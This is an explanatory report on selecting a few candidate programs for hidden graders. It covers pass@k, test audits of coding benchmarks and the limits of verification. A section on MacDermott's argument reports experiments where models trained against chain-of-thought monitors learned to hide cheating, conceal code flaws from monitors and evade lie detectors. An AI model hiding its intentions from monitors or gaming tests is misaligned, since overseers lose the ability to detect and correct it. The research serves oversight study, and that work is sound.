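# Selecting a few submissions for a hidden grader: what the procedure optimizes and where it goes wrong

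## How a few tries against a hidden grader work

An AI system that writes programs, proofs or answers can usually make many attempts at the same task if it has enough computing time, but it can often submit only a few of them. Programming contests limit or penalize submissions, a software maintainer will read one proposed change but not hundreds, and someone who asks a question wants one answer. A grader then decides whether to accept a submission, using tests or criteria that the system cannot see. The system therefore has to choose what to submit using whatever weaker checks it has. It picks attempts that do well on those checks, so the checks' errors carry over into what it submits.

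A *generator*, typically a language model, produces N *candidates*, each a complete answer, program or agent run. A *visible check* is any test or score the system can use before it submits, such as example tests, tests it wrote, or another model's assessment. The *selector* is the rule that uses the visible checks to pick at most k candidates to submit, where k is the *submission budget*. The *hidden grader* evaluates the submitted candidates, and the task counts as solved if it accepts any of them.

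### A programming contest

Much of the research comes from programming contests, where all four parts are easy to identify. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe the usual format in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. Competitors get five to ten problems and about three hours. Each problem statement includes one or more example inputs with the correct outputs. A competitor writes a program, runs it on the examples, fixes it, and submits it to a server, which runs it on a much larger set of hidden tests. The server reports whether the program passed them all, but not necessarily why it failed.

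Contests penalize wrong submissions differently. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly contest for school pupils, the 2026 rules allow 50 submissions per task. Each task has several subtasks, and a contestant's score on a subtask is the best score from any submission, so a wrong program only uses up one of the 50 tries. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) adds 20 minutes to a team's total time for every rejected program on a problem the team eventually solves, except for programs that fail to compile. Teams are ranked by the number of problems solved, and time only breaks ties.

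A program can pass every sample test and still fail the hidden ones. In an experiment in *MExAS* (2026), a test of how thoroughly AI agents search large collections, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had to find the rejected programs among 6,109 contest submissions without access to the hidden tests. It ran the sample tests and focused on the programs that failed them. But 221 of the rejected programs passed every sample test, and the model missed 197 of those.

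The setting is older than today's language models. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) translated line-by-line descriptions of programs into C++. Their system could compile up to 100 programs, one per trial, and run each on public tests. It then submitted one program, which had to pass hidden tests as well. The search raised the success rate from about a quarter, for the system's first-choice translation, to 44.7%. In the notation above, N was at most 100 and k was 1.

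*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger-scale procedure that generates up to 200 programs for a problem, discards the invalid ones, and submits ten that differ from one another as much as possible. It can run five such rounds, which uses up the IOI's fifty submissions. On the IOI 2025 problems, the smaller of the paper's two models averaged 291 points out of 600 with one program per problem, and 360.6 after a single round of ten submissions. A larger model prepared for IOI 2026 scored 535.4 under the contestants' time and submission limits, though outside the official ranking, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant.

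### Coverage and pass@k

*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of the N candidates is correct, whether or not the system submits it. If the candidates are drawn independently and each is correct with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a generator that is correct one time in fifty, coverage is about 18% with ten candidates and about 98% with two hundred.

Most studies count a candidate as correct when the hidden grader accepts it, but graders make mistakes. Li and colleagues read a sample of solutions that had passed the tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and judged about 30% of them wrong.

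Coverage can be much higher than the share of problems for which a system submits a correct answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model of that time, on 128 mathematics problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.44% with 10,000. They also used a majority vote or a reward model (a second model trained to score answers) to pick one final answer per problem. Over the same range, the largest gain in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A correct answer was nearly always among those drawn, but the selector failed to pick it more often than not.

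*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k submitted candidates passes the grader. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who introduced HumanEval and OpenAI's Codex model and who credit the metric itself to Kulal and colleagues. The obvious method is to generate exactly k programs per problem and see whether any passes, but the result swings a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues generate a larger number n instead (200 in their experiments), count the c programs that pass, and work out what share of all possible picks of k programs would contain at least one correct one:

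pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all k picks come from the n − c wrong programs. Papers report the average of this quantity over all problems.

With n = 200, c = 4 and k = 10, the first pick is wrong with probability 196/200. If it is wrong, the second is wrong with probability 195/199, and so on down to 187/191 for the tenth. The ten fractions multiply to about 0.813, so pass@10 is about 18.7%. Putting the observed success rate, 4/200, into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 18.3%. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler estimate is biased. For any k above one, it is too low on average because the curve flattens as p rises.

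*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for the formula: the n programs must be independent draws from the model, and n must be reasonably large relative to k. A more important limit for selection is that the formula gives the success rate of k picks made blindly, while the purpose of a selector is to avoid picking blindly.

The 18.7% success rate of ten random picks from the 200 programs is a useful baseline. A perfect selector would succeed every time, because four of the programs are correct. Selection using the visible checks falls between these two rates, or below 18.7% if the checks are misleading. For example, if a check removes 150 wrong programs and no correct ones, four of the remaining 50 programs are correct, and ten random picks succeed about 60% of the time.

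Chen and colleagues note that one can read pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best of k samples. They also measured what happens without the oracle. With 100 samples per problem, a version of Codex with extra training produced at least one correct program on 77.5% of the problems. When they submitted only the program with the highest probability under the model, averaged over its tokens, they solved 44.5%. A single sample solved 37.7%.

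For a budget of one, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) express the same point as a product in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* The chance of success equals coverage times *conversion*, the chance that the submitted candidate is correct given that the pile contains a correct one. In the Codex experiment, conversion was 44.5/77.5, or about 57%. They point out that coverage is a ceiling one can compute only afterwards, because it requires the hidden grades.

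Yang and colleagues also held coverage fixed and changed only the selector. They saved three programs from each of five models on each of 100 contest problems, which gave 500 cases. When a model judged which program to submit, 376 of the submissions were correct, compared with 453 when they simply submitted the program that passed the most public examples. Much of the gap arose because the judge often returned no usable choice, and submitting the first available program in those cases would have recovered 61 submissions. Choosing among three programs is also weak evidence about choosing among thousands, where a wrong program has many more chances to pass the examples by luck.

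### AlphaCode's metric and its reversed letters

AlphaCode was an early system to generate candidates in very large numbers, up to a million per problem, and Li and colleagues needed a metric that separated the number of candidates from the number of submissions. They report "n@k", the percentage of problems solved with n submissions chosen from k samples. Their k is the number of candidates, which this report calls N, and their n is the submission budget, which this report calls k. Their "10@1M" therefore means N = 1,000,000 and k = 10.

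The selector in this metric may use anything a human competitor could see, such as the example tests, but not the hidden tests. AlphaCode's selector kept the programs that passed the example tests and grouped them by behaviour. Li and colleagues cap the number of submissions to stand in for the penalties of a real contest and to stop a system from raising its score simply by running an unreasonable number of programs against the hidden tests.

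Ordinary pass@k is the special case in which the system submits all k candidates it generates, written "k@k" in AlphaCode's notation. It is the upper bound on what any selector can reach from k candidates. With ten submissions allowed per problem, AlphaCode's largest model solved 21.0% of the validation problems when it generated a thousand candidates for each and 34.2% when it generated a million. Even the best selector tested fell well short of the upper bound.

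In "pass@k", k can mean the number of samples generated, when the system submits them all, or the number of submissions allowed, when a separate selector chooses among the samples. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the second meaning and the same letters as here. A model generates N responses, returns up to k of them, and succeeds if any one is right. The paper scores a strategy by its *regret*, the gap between the best achievable quality and the expected quality of the best response among the k. When answers are either right or wrong, minimizing regret is the same as maximizing pass@k.

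### Why a budget above one rewards variety

The best choice for a single submission is the candidate most likely to be right, but picking two or more submissions the same way can be a mistake.

Suppose a problem statement is ambiguous and the candidate programs fall into three groups, A, B and C, where all programs in a group compute the same thing. At most one group can be right. A is right with probability 0.40, B with 0.25 and C with 0.15, and all three are wrong with probability 0.20. We can submit two programs.

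| Submissions | Expected number correct | Chance that any is correct |
|---|---|---|
| A and a second copy of A | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| A and B | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| A and C | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Submitting A twice gives the highest expected number of correct submissions, but the second copy passes exactly when the first does, so it doesn't raise the chance of solving the task. B is less likely to be right than A, but it raises that chance by the full 25 points because it is right only where A is wrong. Even C is a better second submission than another copy of A.

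The principle holds beyond this simple case, even when the answers are not independent or more than one can be right. *Direct Pass@k Optimization for Thought Pruning* (2026) gives a short proof. Adding an answer to a set raises the chance of success by the probability that the new answer is right while every answer already in the set is wrong. This probability is never negative, so another answer can't lower the chance of success. The same answer also adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set it contains, and often adds less, because the larger set leaves no additional cases in which every existing answer is wrong. A function with these two properties is called monotone and submodular.

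So a selector can't simply rank candidates by their individual odds and take the top k. Suppose a fourth behaviour, D, is right 38% of the time, but 35 of those 38 percentage points come from cases where A is also right. On its own, D is almost as good as A and far better than C, but submitted alongside A, it adds only three points to the chance of a correct submission, while C adds fifteen.

Researchers design generators as well as selectors with this in mind. Language models have a temperature setting that controls how freely they depart from their most probable wording. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, and they attributed the difference to the greater diversity of samples at high temperature. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that training a model for the best result in a set of samples, rather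 than the usual average, preserves the diversity of its output and leads it to solve more problems. For selection, Ficek and colleagues pick their ten submissions by repeatedly taking the program least similar to those already chosen.

However, submitting a variety of candidates means using some submissions on unlikely behaviours, which leaves fewer for likely ones. The table above works only because it gives the probabilities, which a real selector has to infer from visible checks. When a check is noisy, the candidate with the highest score tends to be worse than its score suggests, an effect known as the winner's curse.

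### Three views of the arrangement

Views differ on how much harm those errors do. One view is that a small submission budget limits the harm, because a system with ten tries has little room to exploit the hidden grader's flaws. Another is that drawing more candidates lets more wrong answers through, because more programs pass the visible checks by accident. A more hopeful view is that better grouping and ranking of the candidates can make up for weak checks. Much of the disagreement is about whether agreement among candidates indicates that an answer is right, whether a system that learns from its earlier submissions loses the protection of a small budget, and whether generators write candidates to pass the visible tests instead of solving the task.

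## The view that a small submission budget keeps selection honest

A grader that wrongly accepts one bad program in a thousand is fairly safe from a system that may submit ten programs. It is useless against a system that may submit a hundred thousand. The case for small budgets starts from this difference. Suppose each wrong candidate passes the hidden grader with probability q, independently of the others. If a system submits m wrong candidates, the chance that at least one of them passes is

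1 − (1 − q)^m

| Wrong submissions | q = 0.001 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The budget helps even when the errors are not independent. The chance of any false pass is at most m times q however the errors are correlated, so ten submissions at q = 0.001 carry a risk of at most 1%. If all ten programs share one bug and pass or fail together, the risk is only 0.1%.

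Li and colleagues cited this risk as one reason for limiting AlphaCode to ten submissions per problem, and OpenAI's researchers kept the same number in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They ran ten independent submissions against the full set of tests. Conditions differ slightly for human contestants on Codeforces, the contest site the researchers simulated, who see results only from a smaller set of preliminary tests during the contest.

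A similar problem arises when companies choose which model to enter on a public leaderboard. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, cite evidence that companies privately tested up to 27 variants of a model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before releasing the one that scored best. They propose a contest in which each team commits to a single model before anyone outside the organizing committee sees the tasks, which amounts to a submission budget of one.

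However, the q in the formula must be the false-pass rate of the candidates the system actually submits, and selection can greatly raise that rate. AlphaCode's filter on the example tests removes about 99% of its programs. Suppose one wrong program in a thousand would pass the hidden grader, and the grader's tests include the examples. The filter then keeps every wrong program that would pass the grader but removes about 99% of the others, so about one in ten of the remaining wrong programs would pass the grader. Ten random picks from those would include a false pass about 65% of the time, compared with 1% without the filter.

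Filtering is still worthwhile because it also makes correct programs more common among the survivors. But a budget of ten limits only the number of submissions, and each wrong one may be much more likely to pass than the grader's raw error rate suggests. A small budget therefore keeps selection honest only if the grader rarely accepts wrong programs, even those that have already passed other tests.

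### How often hidden graders accept wrong answers

Li and colleagues checked this by hand for three collections of programming problems: APPS, HumanEval and their own CodeContests. For each, they took 50 random problems that a mid-sized version of AlphaCode had apparently solved and examined one accepted program per problem. They checked CodeContests twice, before and after improving its tests.

| Problems | Tests per problem | Candidates per problem | Accepted but wrong | Accepted but wrong or too slow |
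|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 200 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, raw | 12 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final | 204 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

To get from 62% to 4%, they made new test inputs by altering existing ones, for example by changing a number slightly or swapping characters. They kept an input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output on it. They also dropped evaluation problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems whose tests all had the same answer, which a program could pass by always printing "YES".

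The 4% figure is encouraging, but it comes from two wrong programs out of fifty, so the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%. It also leaves out slow programs. Nearly half of the accepted programs were either wrong or too slow for the contest's time limits.

These percentages give the share of accepted programs that are wrong, whereas q is the share of wrong programs that the grader accepts. Suppose q is 0.001 and one program in fifty is correct. Out of 50,000 submissions, the grader accepts 1,000 correct programs and about 49 wrong ones, so just under 5% of the accepted programs are wrong. On a harder problem, where only one program in 10,000 is correct, the same grader accepts about ten wrong programs for every correct one. An audit on easy problems can therefore make a grader look much more reliable than it would be on hard ones.

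Adding tests can also cause the opposite error, rejecting correct programs. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked the tests in the full CodeContests collection, most of which is training data, against 1.72 million human submissions already labelled correct or incorrect. Only 67.1% of the generated test inputs met the constraints in the problem statements. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least nine out of ten correct programs. Some did so because of invalid inputs, and others because the problem had several right answers and the grader accepted only one.

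Wang and colleagues wrote a new set of tests, but these also have gaps. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found about 6,000 submissions for which the new tests' results differed from the known verdicts. They built an AI agent that reads a program and writes an input meant to break it, and these inputs exposed wrong programs that the existing tests had accepted.

### Audits of software benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

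Many recent audits concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported by users of open-source Python projects. An AI agent gets a report and the project's code, and submits a patch, which is a change to the code. The benchmark then runs tests the agent has not seen.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined the passing patches from three agents. The benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the problem. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to compare each patch with the developers' own fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. Different behaviour is not always wrong, so they inspected a sample of 77 by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. From this they estimated that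 about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which had raised the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

A year later, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a higher figure. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents on the leaderboard and ran them against stronger tests. To create these tests, they had a model produce subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the agents' patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

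In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the code had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. In cases like this, people could disagree about what the original report required. Yu and colleagues used the developers' fix when writing their tests and tried to remove any tests that only checked for the same implementation. If some of those remained, the 19.78% figure is too high.

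Human reviewers are stricter still. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. METR adjusted this estimate for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had adopted. Some of the rejected patches worked but were badly written, so this figure is not a rate of wrong answers in the same sense as the other two.

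OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, mainly for reasons other than incorrect patches passing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Of these, 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required a particular implementation. In one case, the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description did not mention, so a correct patch with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

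METR found this much less often. Its maintainers reviewed rejected patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI had deliberately chosen problems that a model struggled with, where faulty tests should be more common, and METR's sample was small.

A small budget does more harm when the grader has such faults. If the grader rejects a correct patch over a function name, a second submission with a different name might pass. Some of the gain from a larger budget is therefore legitimate, because it makes up for the grader's mistakes.

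OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the developers' fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. A submission limit doesn't protect against this, since a system that remembers the answer needs only one try.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. AI-assisted reviewers found that the main fault in 4.1% of tasks was tests that accepted incomplete patches, while human engineers found this in 9.4%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks, also found many lenient tests. One task required letting users register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied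 one.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports the figure closest to q. Datacurve had an AI judge assess patches from ten model configurations and found that SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The rates for DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark, were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has an interest in this comparison, and the AI judge will also have made mistakes.

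Even so, the small-budget view depends heavily on the grader. If 8.5% is the chance that a wrong patch passes, ten wrong patches have a 59% chance of producing at least one false pass when their errors are independent, and an 8.5% chance when they all share the same mistake. At DeepSWE's rate of 0.3%, the chance over ten tries is at most 3%.

### MacDermott's argument about discarding failures

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay, summarizes a related argument that the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott made in 2025. The argument concerns tests for whether an AI system is aligned, meaning roughly that it pursues the goals its developers intend. Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned system, and only 10% of them work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned systems fail. But the test is easy to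 get around, because a misaligned system that fails it needs only a small change to pass.

The developer could use the test during training and penalize the system for failing. MacDermott expects this to leave the chance of an aligned system at about 10%, because training would turn misaligned systems that fail into misaligned systems that pass. Or the developer could train without the test, apply it only at the end, discard any system that fails, and start again with another idea. Then the first system to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned.

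The 50% comes from Bayes' rule. Out of 1,000 systems trained from ideas on the list, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. So half of the systems that pass are aligned:

P(aligned | pass) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

Odds are often easier to use. The odds that a system is aligned start at 1 to 9. Aligned systems are nine times as likely to pass as misaligned ones, and multiplying the starting odds by this likelihood ratio gives even odds that a passing system is aligned.

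The calculation doesn't depend on how many systems the developer discards. It takes between five and six attempts on average to get a pass, but a system that passes on the twentieth attempt is as likely to be aligned as one that passes on the first. The calculation does require the developer to draw each system without regard to the test. Misaligned systems then pass only by luck, and nothing in the process produces more of them. If the developer studied each failure and adjusted the next attempt to avoid it, the 50% would no longer follow.

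For programs, this means that selection by a pass-or-fail check is safer when the generator wrote its candidates without aiming at that check. It also suggests that the reliability of selection depends on more than the number of tries, since a short period of training against a test may make the test less reliable than a thousand blind draws would.

The 10% is less well supported than the 50%, because Bayes' rule can't be used to predict what training against a test will do to a system. MacDermott's figure rests on a judgement that training will only teach the system the easy way around the test.

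### Objections to the argument

The 50% depends heavily on the starting numbers. If only 1% of the ideas work, and aligned systems are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, then passing moves the odds that a system is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, a chance of about 2%. Passing seven independent tests of that quality would raise the chance to 56%, but tests that look for the same signs of trouble will tend to miss the same misaligned systems. Graders for programs can be far stronger. One that accepts every correct program and one wrong program in a thousand has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, so passing it would raise a program's chance of being correct from 1% to 91%.

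A more serious problem is that the ideas may succeed or fail together, for example because they all come from the same few researchers or rest on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does, and that the test's errors are still independent. If the first system passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is aligned is only 10%, because the first failure was evidence that none of the ideas work. If the first two fail and the third passes, the chance is about 1%.

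A developer who keeps going until something passes always ends up with a system that passed, whether or not the ideas work. Averaged over all cases, the chance that this system is aligned is 10%, so the test has achieved nothing. Real cases lie somewhere between this one and one where the ideas are fully independent.

Here a limit on tries does protect the developer, and the same holds for programs. If a generator has misread a problem, all of its candidates may be wrong, and a system that keeps drawing until one passes the check will eventually accept a wrong one. A system that stops after a few failures will sometimes leave a problem unsolved that it could have solved, but it will submit fewer wrong programs.

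Another objection is that MacDermott's comparison leaves out the good that training against a test can do. The chance that a passing system is aligned depends on how common aligned systems are to begin with and how well the test distinguishes them from misaligned ones. Training against the test will probably make the test less accurate, but it may also make aligned systems more common. In MacDermott's example, if training raises the share of aligned systems from 10% to above 50%, the developer does better than by discarding failures, even if the test becomes useless because every system passes. Training against the test also takes only one training run instead of five or six.

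Whether it can do so is a question for experiments, and *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects several. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) In one, OpenAI researchers trained a model on coding tasks while a second model read its reasoning and penalized signs of cheating. The first model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning, much as MacDermott would predict. But the second model could not see the first model's code, so hiding the intention was probably easier than giving up cheating.

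Other results are more favourable to training. Anthropic researchers trained a model to hide flaws in code from a monitor. When the monitor read only the code, or judged only the reasoning, the model used its reasoning to hide flaws better. When the researchers combined the two monitors, reasoning no longer helped the model. The research group FAR trained models against a lie detector. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. With a stronger detector, or with training methods that kept the model close to an honest starting point, they lied less than 25% of the time.

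The essay concludes that developers should probably use some of their checks in training and hold others back for evaluation. A held-back check is of little use if it misses the same things as the checks used in training. One proposal is to train against a fixed *probe*, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, and then build a new probe to see whether the model has really changed.

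A hidden grader is a check that has been held back, and a small submission budget helps keep it that way. But if its tests resemble the visible ones, a wrong program that passes the visible tests will probably pass the hidden ones too, even on its first submission.

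## The view that drawing more candidates lets more wrong answers through

Even if the hidden grader never makes a mistake, a system can fail a task for which it has generated a correct candidate, because some wrong candidates also pass the visible checks. If the system draws ten times as many candidates, about ten times as many wrong ones will pass those checks.

In 2024, drawing many candidates seemed to let a weaker model overtake stronger ones. Brown and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model of that time, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software problems similar to SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each. With 250 attempts, at least one patch passed the tests on 56% of the problems, while the best single-attempt system solved 43%. But the 56% is coverage, and a system that had to choose a patch using weaker tests would also find wrong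 patches that pass them.

### The success formula and its ceiling

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance that a single submission is correct when the visible check only accepts or rejects. For each task, the formula uses the probability p that the generator produces a correct candidate, the probability t that the check accepts a correct candidate, and the probability f that it accepts a wrong one.

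The generator produces a correct candidate that the check accepts with probability a = tp, and a wrong candidate that the check accepts with probability f(1 − p). In total, the check accepts a candidate with probability

s = a + f(1 − p)

Now suppose the system draws N candidates independently and submits one of the accepted ones at random, or nothing if the check rejects them all. The chance that the check accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − s)^N. Any accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, however many others passed. So

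P(success) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and the chance of success levels off at a/s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. This limit is the *precision ceiling*. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is accepted, but it doesn't raise that share.

Iyengar's proof also shows that a system with one submission and no other way to choose can stop drawing candidates as soon as one passes the check. This is because picking an accepted candidate at random is equivalent to shuffling all the candidates and taking the first one that the check accepts. In a simulation on CodeContests problems, stopping there gave about the same success and used 5% to 25% less computing.

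In odds, as in MacDermott's argument, the ceiling is the generator's p/(1 − p) times the check's likelihood ratio, t/f.

### Two tasks with the same check

Suppose a check accepts every correct program and 2% of wrong ones, so t = 1 and f = 0.02. Suppose also that one candidate in a hundred is correct on an easier task and one in ten thousand on a harder task.

| Candidates drawn | Easier task: coverage | Easier task: one submission succeeds | Harder task: coverage | Harder task: one submission succeeds |
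|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 34% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 34% | over 99.9% | 0.5% |

With 100,000 candidates, the generator has almost certainly solved both tasks. On the easier task, the check accepts about 1,000 correct programs and 1,980 wrong ones, so the ceiling is about 34%. On the harder task, it accepts about 10 correct programs and 2,000 wrong ones, so the ceiling is about 0.5%.

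A larger submission budget helps far more with the easier task than with the harder one. When N is very large, k random picks from the accepted candidates succeed with probability 1 − (1 − a/s)^k. Ten submissions solve the easier task about 98% of the time but the harder one only about 5% of the time. Fifty submissions, the IOI's limit, would solve the harder task only about 22% of the time, and a 50% chance would take about 140.

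The result depends on how p compares with f. When the generator is correct about as often as the check accepts a wrong program, the ceiling is about 50% and a few submissions are enough. When p is hundreds of times smaller than f, no realistic budget is enough, and only a better check can help. Cutting f from 0.02 to 0.0002 would raise the harder task's ceiling to about 33%.

Wrongful rejections also lower the ceiling when f is above zero, because more wrong candidates can pass before a correct one does. If a check never accepts a wrong answer, as with a proof checker, but sometimes rejects a correct one, the system only has to draw more candidates. If the check in the example rejected half of all correct programs, the easier task's ceiling would fall from 34% to about 20%.

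A weak check does little harm when the system draws few candidates. Iyengar shows that wrongful acceptances reduce the chance of success by at most N times f, where N is the number of candidates and f is the fraction of wrong programs that the check accepts. If a check accepts one wrong program in 10,000 and the system draws a hundred candidates, the reduction is at most one percentage point.

### Measurements with faulty checks

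Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured how errors in a check affect success. A small language model answered 512 school arithmetic questions 32 times each, and about 21% of its answers were correct. Using a perfect check to choose one answer per question raised this to 77%, which was also the coverage. Hou then reversed each of the check's verdicts with a fixed probability. Success fell to 53% when that probability was 10%, to 29% when it was 30%, and back to 21% when it was 50%, because the verdicts then carried no information.

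By the formula, reversing 10% of verdicts lowers the ceiling much more on questions the model rarely gets right. If the model gets a question right half the time, the ceiling is 90%. If it gets a question right 5% of the time, the ceiling is 32%, because most of the answers that pass are wrong.

Real checks make more errors on some tasks than on others. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for CodeContests problems against the public tests and then against all the tests. On most problems the public tests accepted no wrong programs, but on a few they accepted many. A system that used the public tests to choose one submission kept improving as it drew more candidates. It solved 2.9% of the problems with a budget equal to four samples from an 8-billion-parameter model, and 15.3% with a budget equal to 256. So the ceiling is real, but a system can be far below it where the visible tests are good.

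Some tests also give different results on different runs. Brown and colleagues found inconsistent results for the same patch on 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems. Two of these problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. Some patches that didn't sort the items passed on some runs and failed on others, and a system that tries hundreds of patches will get many passes by chance.

### What a wrong submission costs

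In Iyengar's formula, the chance of success on a task never falls as N grows, so the ceiling alone is not a reason to draw fewer candidates. But the chance of submitting something wrong instead of nothing grows too. On the harder task above, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the chance of a correct submission from 0.09% to 0.5%, and the chance of a wrong one from 18% to over 99%. This is a small gain in a contest that ignores wrong submissions, but probably a large loss for someone who will run the program.

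Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many tests to HumanEval and to MBPP, a similar set of problems. They used the original tests as the visible check and the extended tests to determine which programs were correct. For each model, from small open ones to GPT-4o, they collected at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

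One problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program from the model CodeGen-6B returned them but rounded them down to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed, but it failed an extended test with decimals. Other programs passed the original tests but mishandled an empty input or ran too slowly on a large one. Some of these cases are debatable, because the problems don't always specify what to do with unusual inputs.

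Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. The share of these programs that were correct rose almost linearly with the model's accuracy on a single try. For some of the weaker models, this share was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try, so they can't match one attempt by GPT-4o however many programs they draw.

That conclusion holds for a single submission. With several submissions, a weaker model could do better on problems where at least a reasonable fraction of its passing programs are correct. Much of the effect came from problems with poor tests. Less than 90% of the passing programs were correct on 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ problems analyzed, and on 128 of the 321 MBPP+ problems.

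They then ran an experiment on HumanEval that penalized wrong submissions. They put each problem's 200 programs in random order and, from the first K, submitted the first program that passed the original tests. A correct submission earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a fixed number of points, and submitting nothing scored 0. They repeated this 1,000 times with different orders and looked for the K with the highest average score, without counting the compute used.

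When a wrong submission carried a four-point penalty, the best K was five or less for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues compared. In many other cases it was below ten. With a high enough penalty the best K was zero, meaning the system should not attempt the problem. At low penalties, the best K was much higher for the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, because their errors increased only slowly with K. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference.

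These models are small by today's standards and were tested on short problems that current models solve easily, so the particular values of K are out of date. The reason for stopping early still applies to any generator that solves some tasks much less reliably than others.

### Why later attempts are more often wrong

As in the objection to MacDermott's argument, early failures suggest that a problem is hard. A system only reaches its hundredth program if the check rejected the first 99, which happens mostly on hard problems.

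Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a model that has only easy and hard problems. Using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, 58% of problems are easy, and the generator is correct 87% of the time on these and 13% of the time on hard ones. The check accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following results for a system that stops as soon as a program passes:

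| Attempt | Chance that the problem is easy | Chance that a passing program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 42% |

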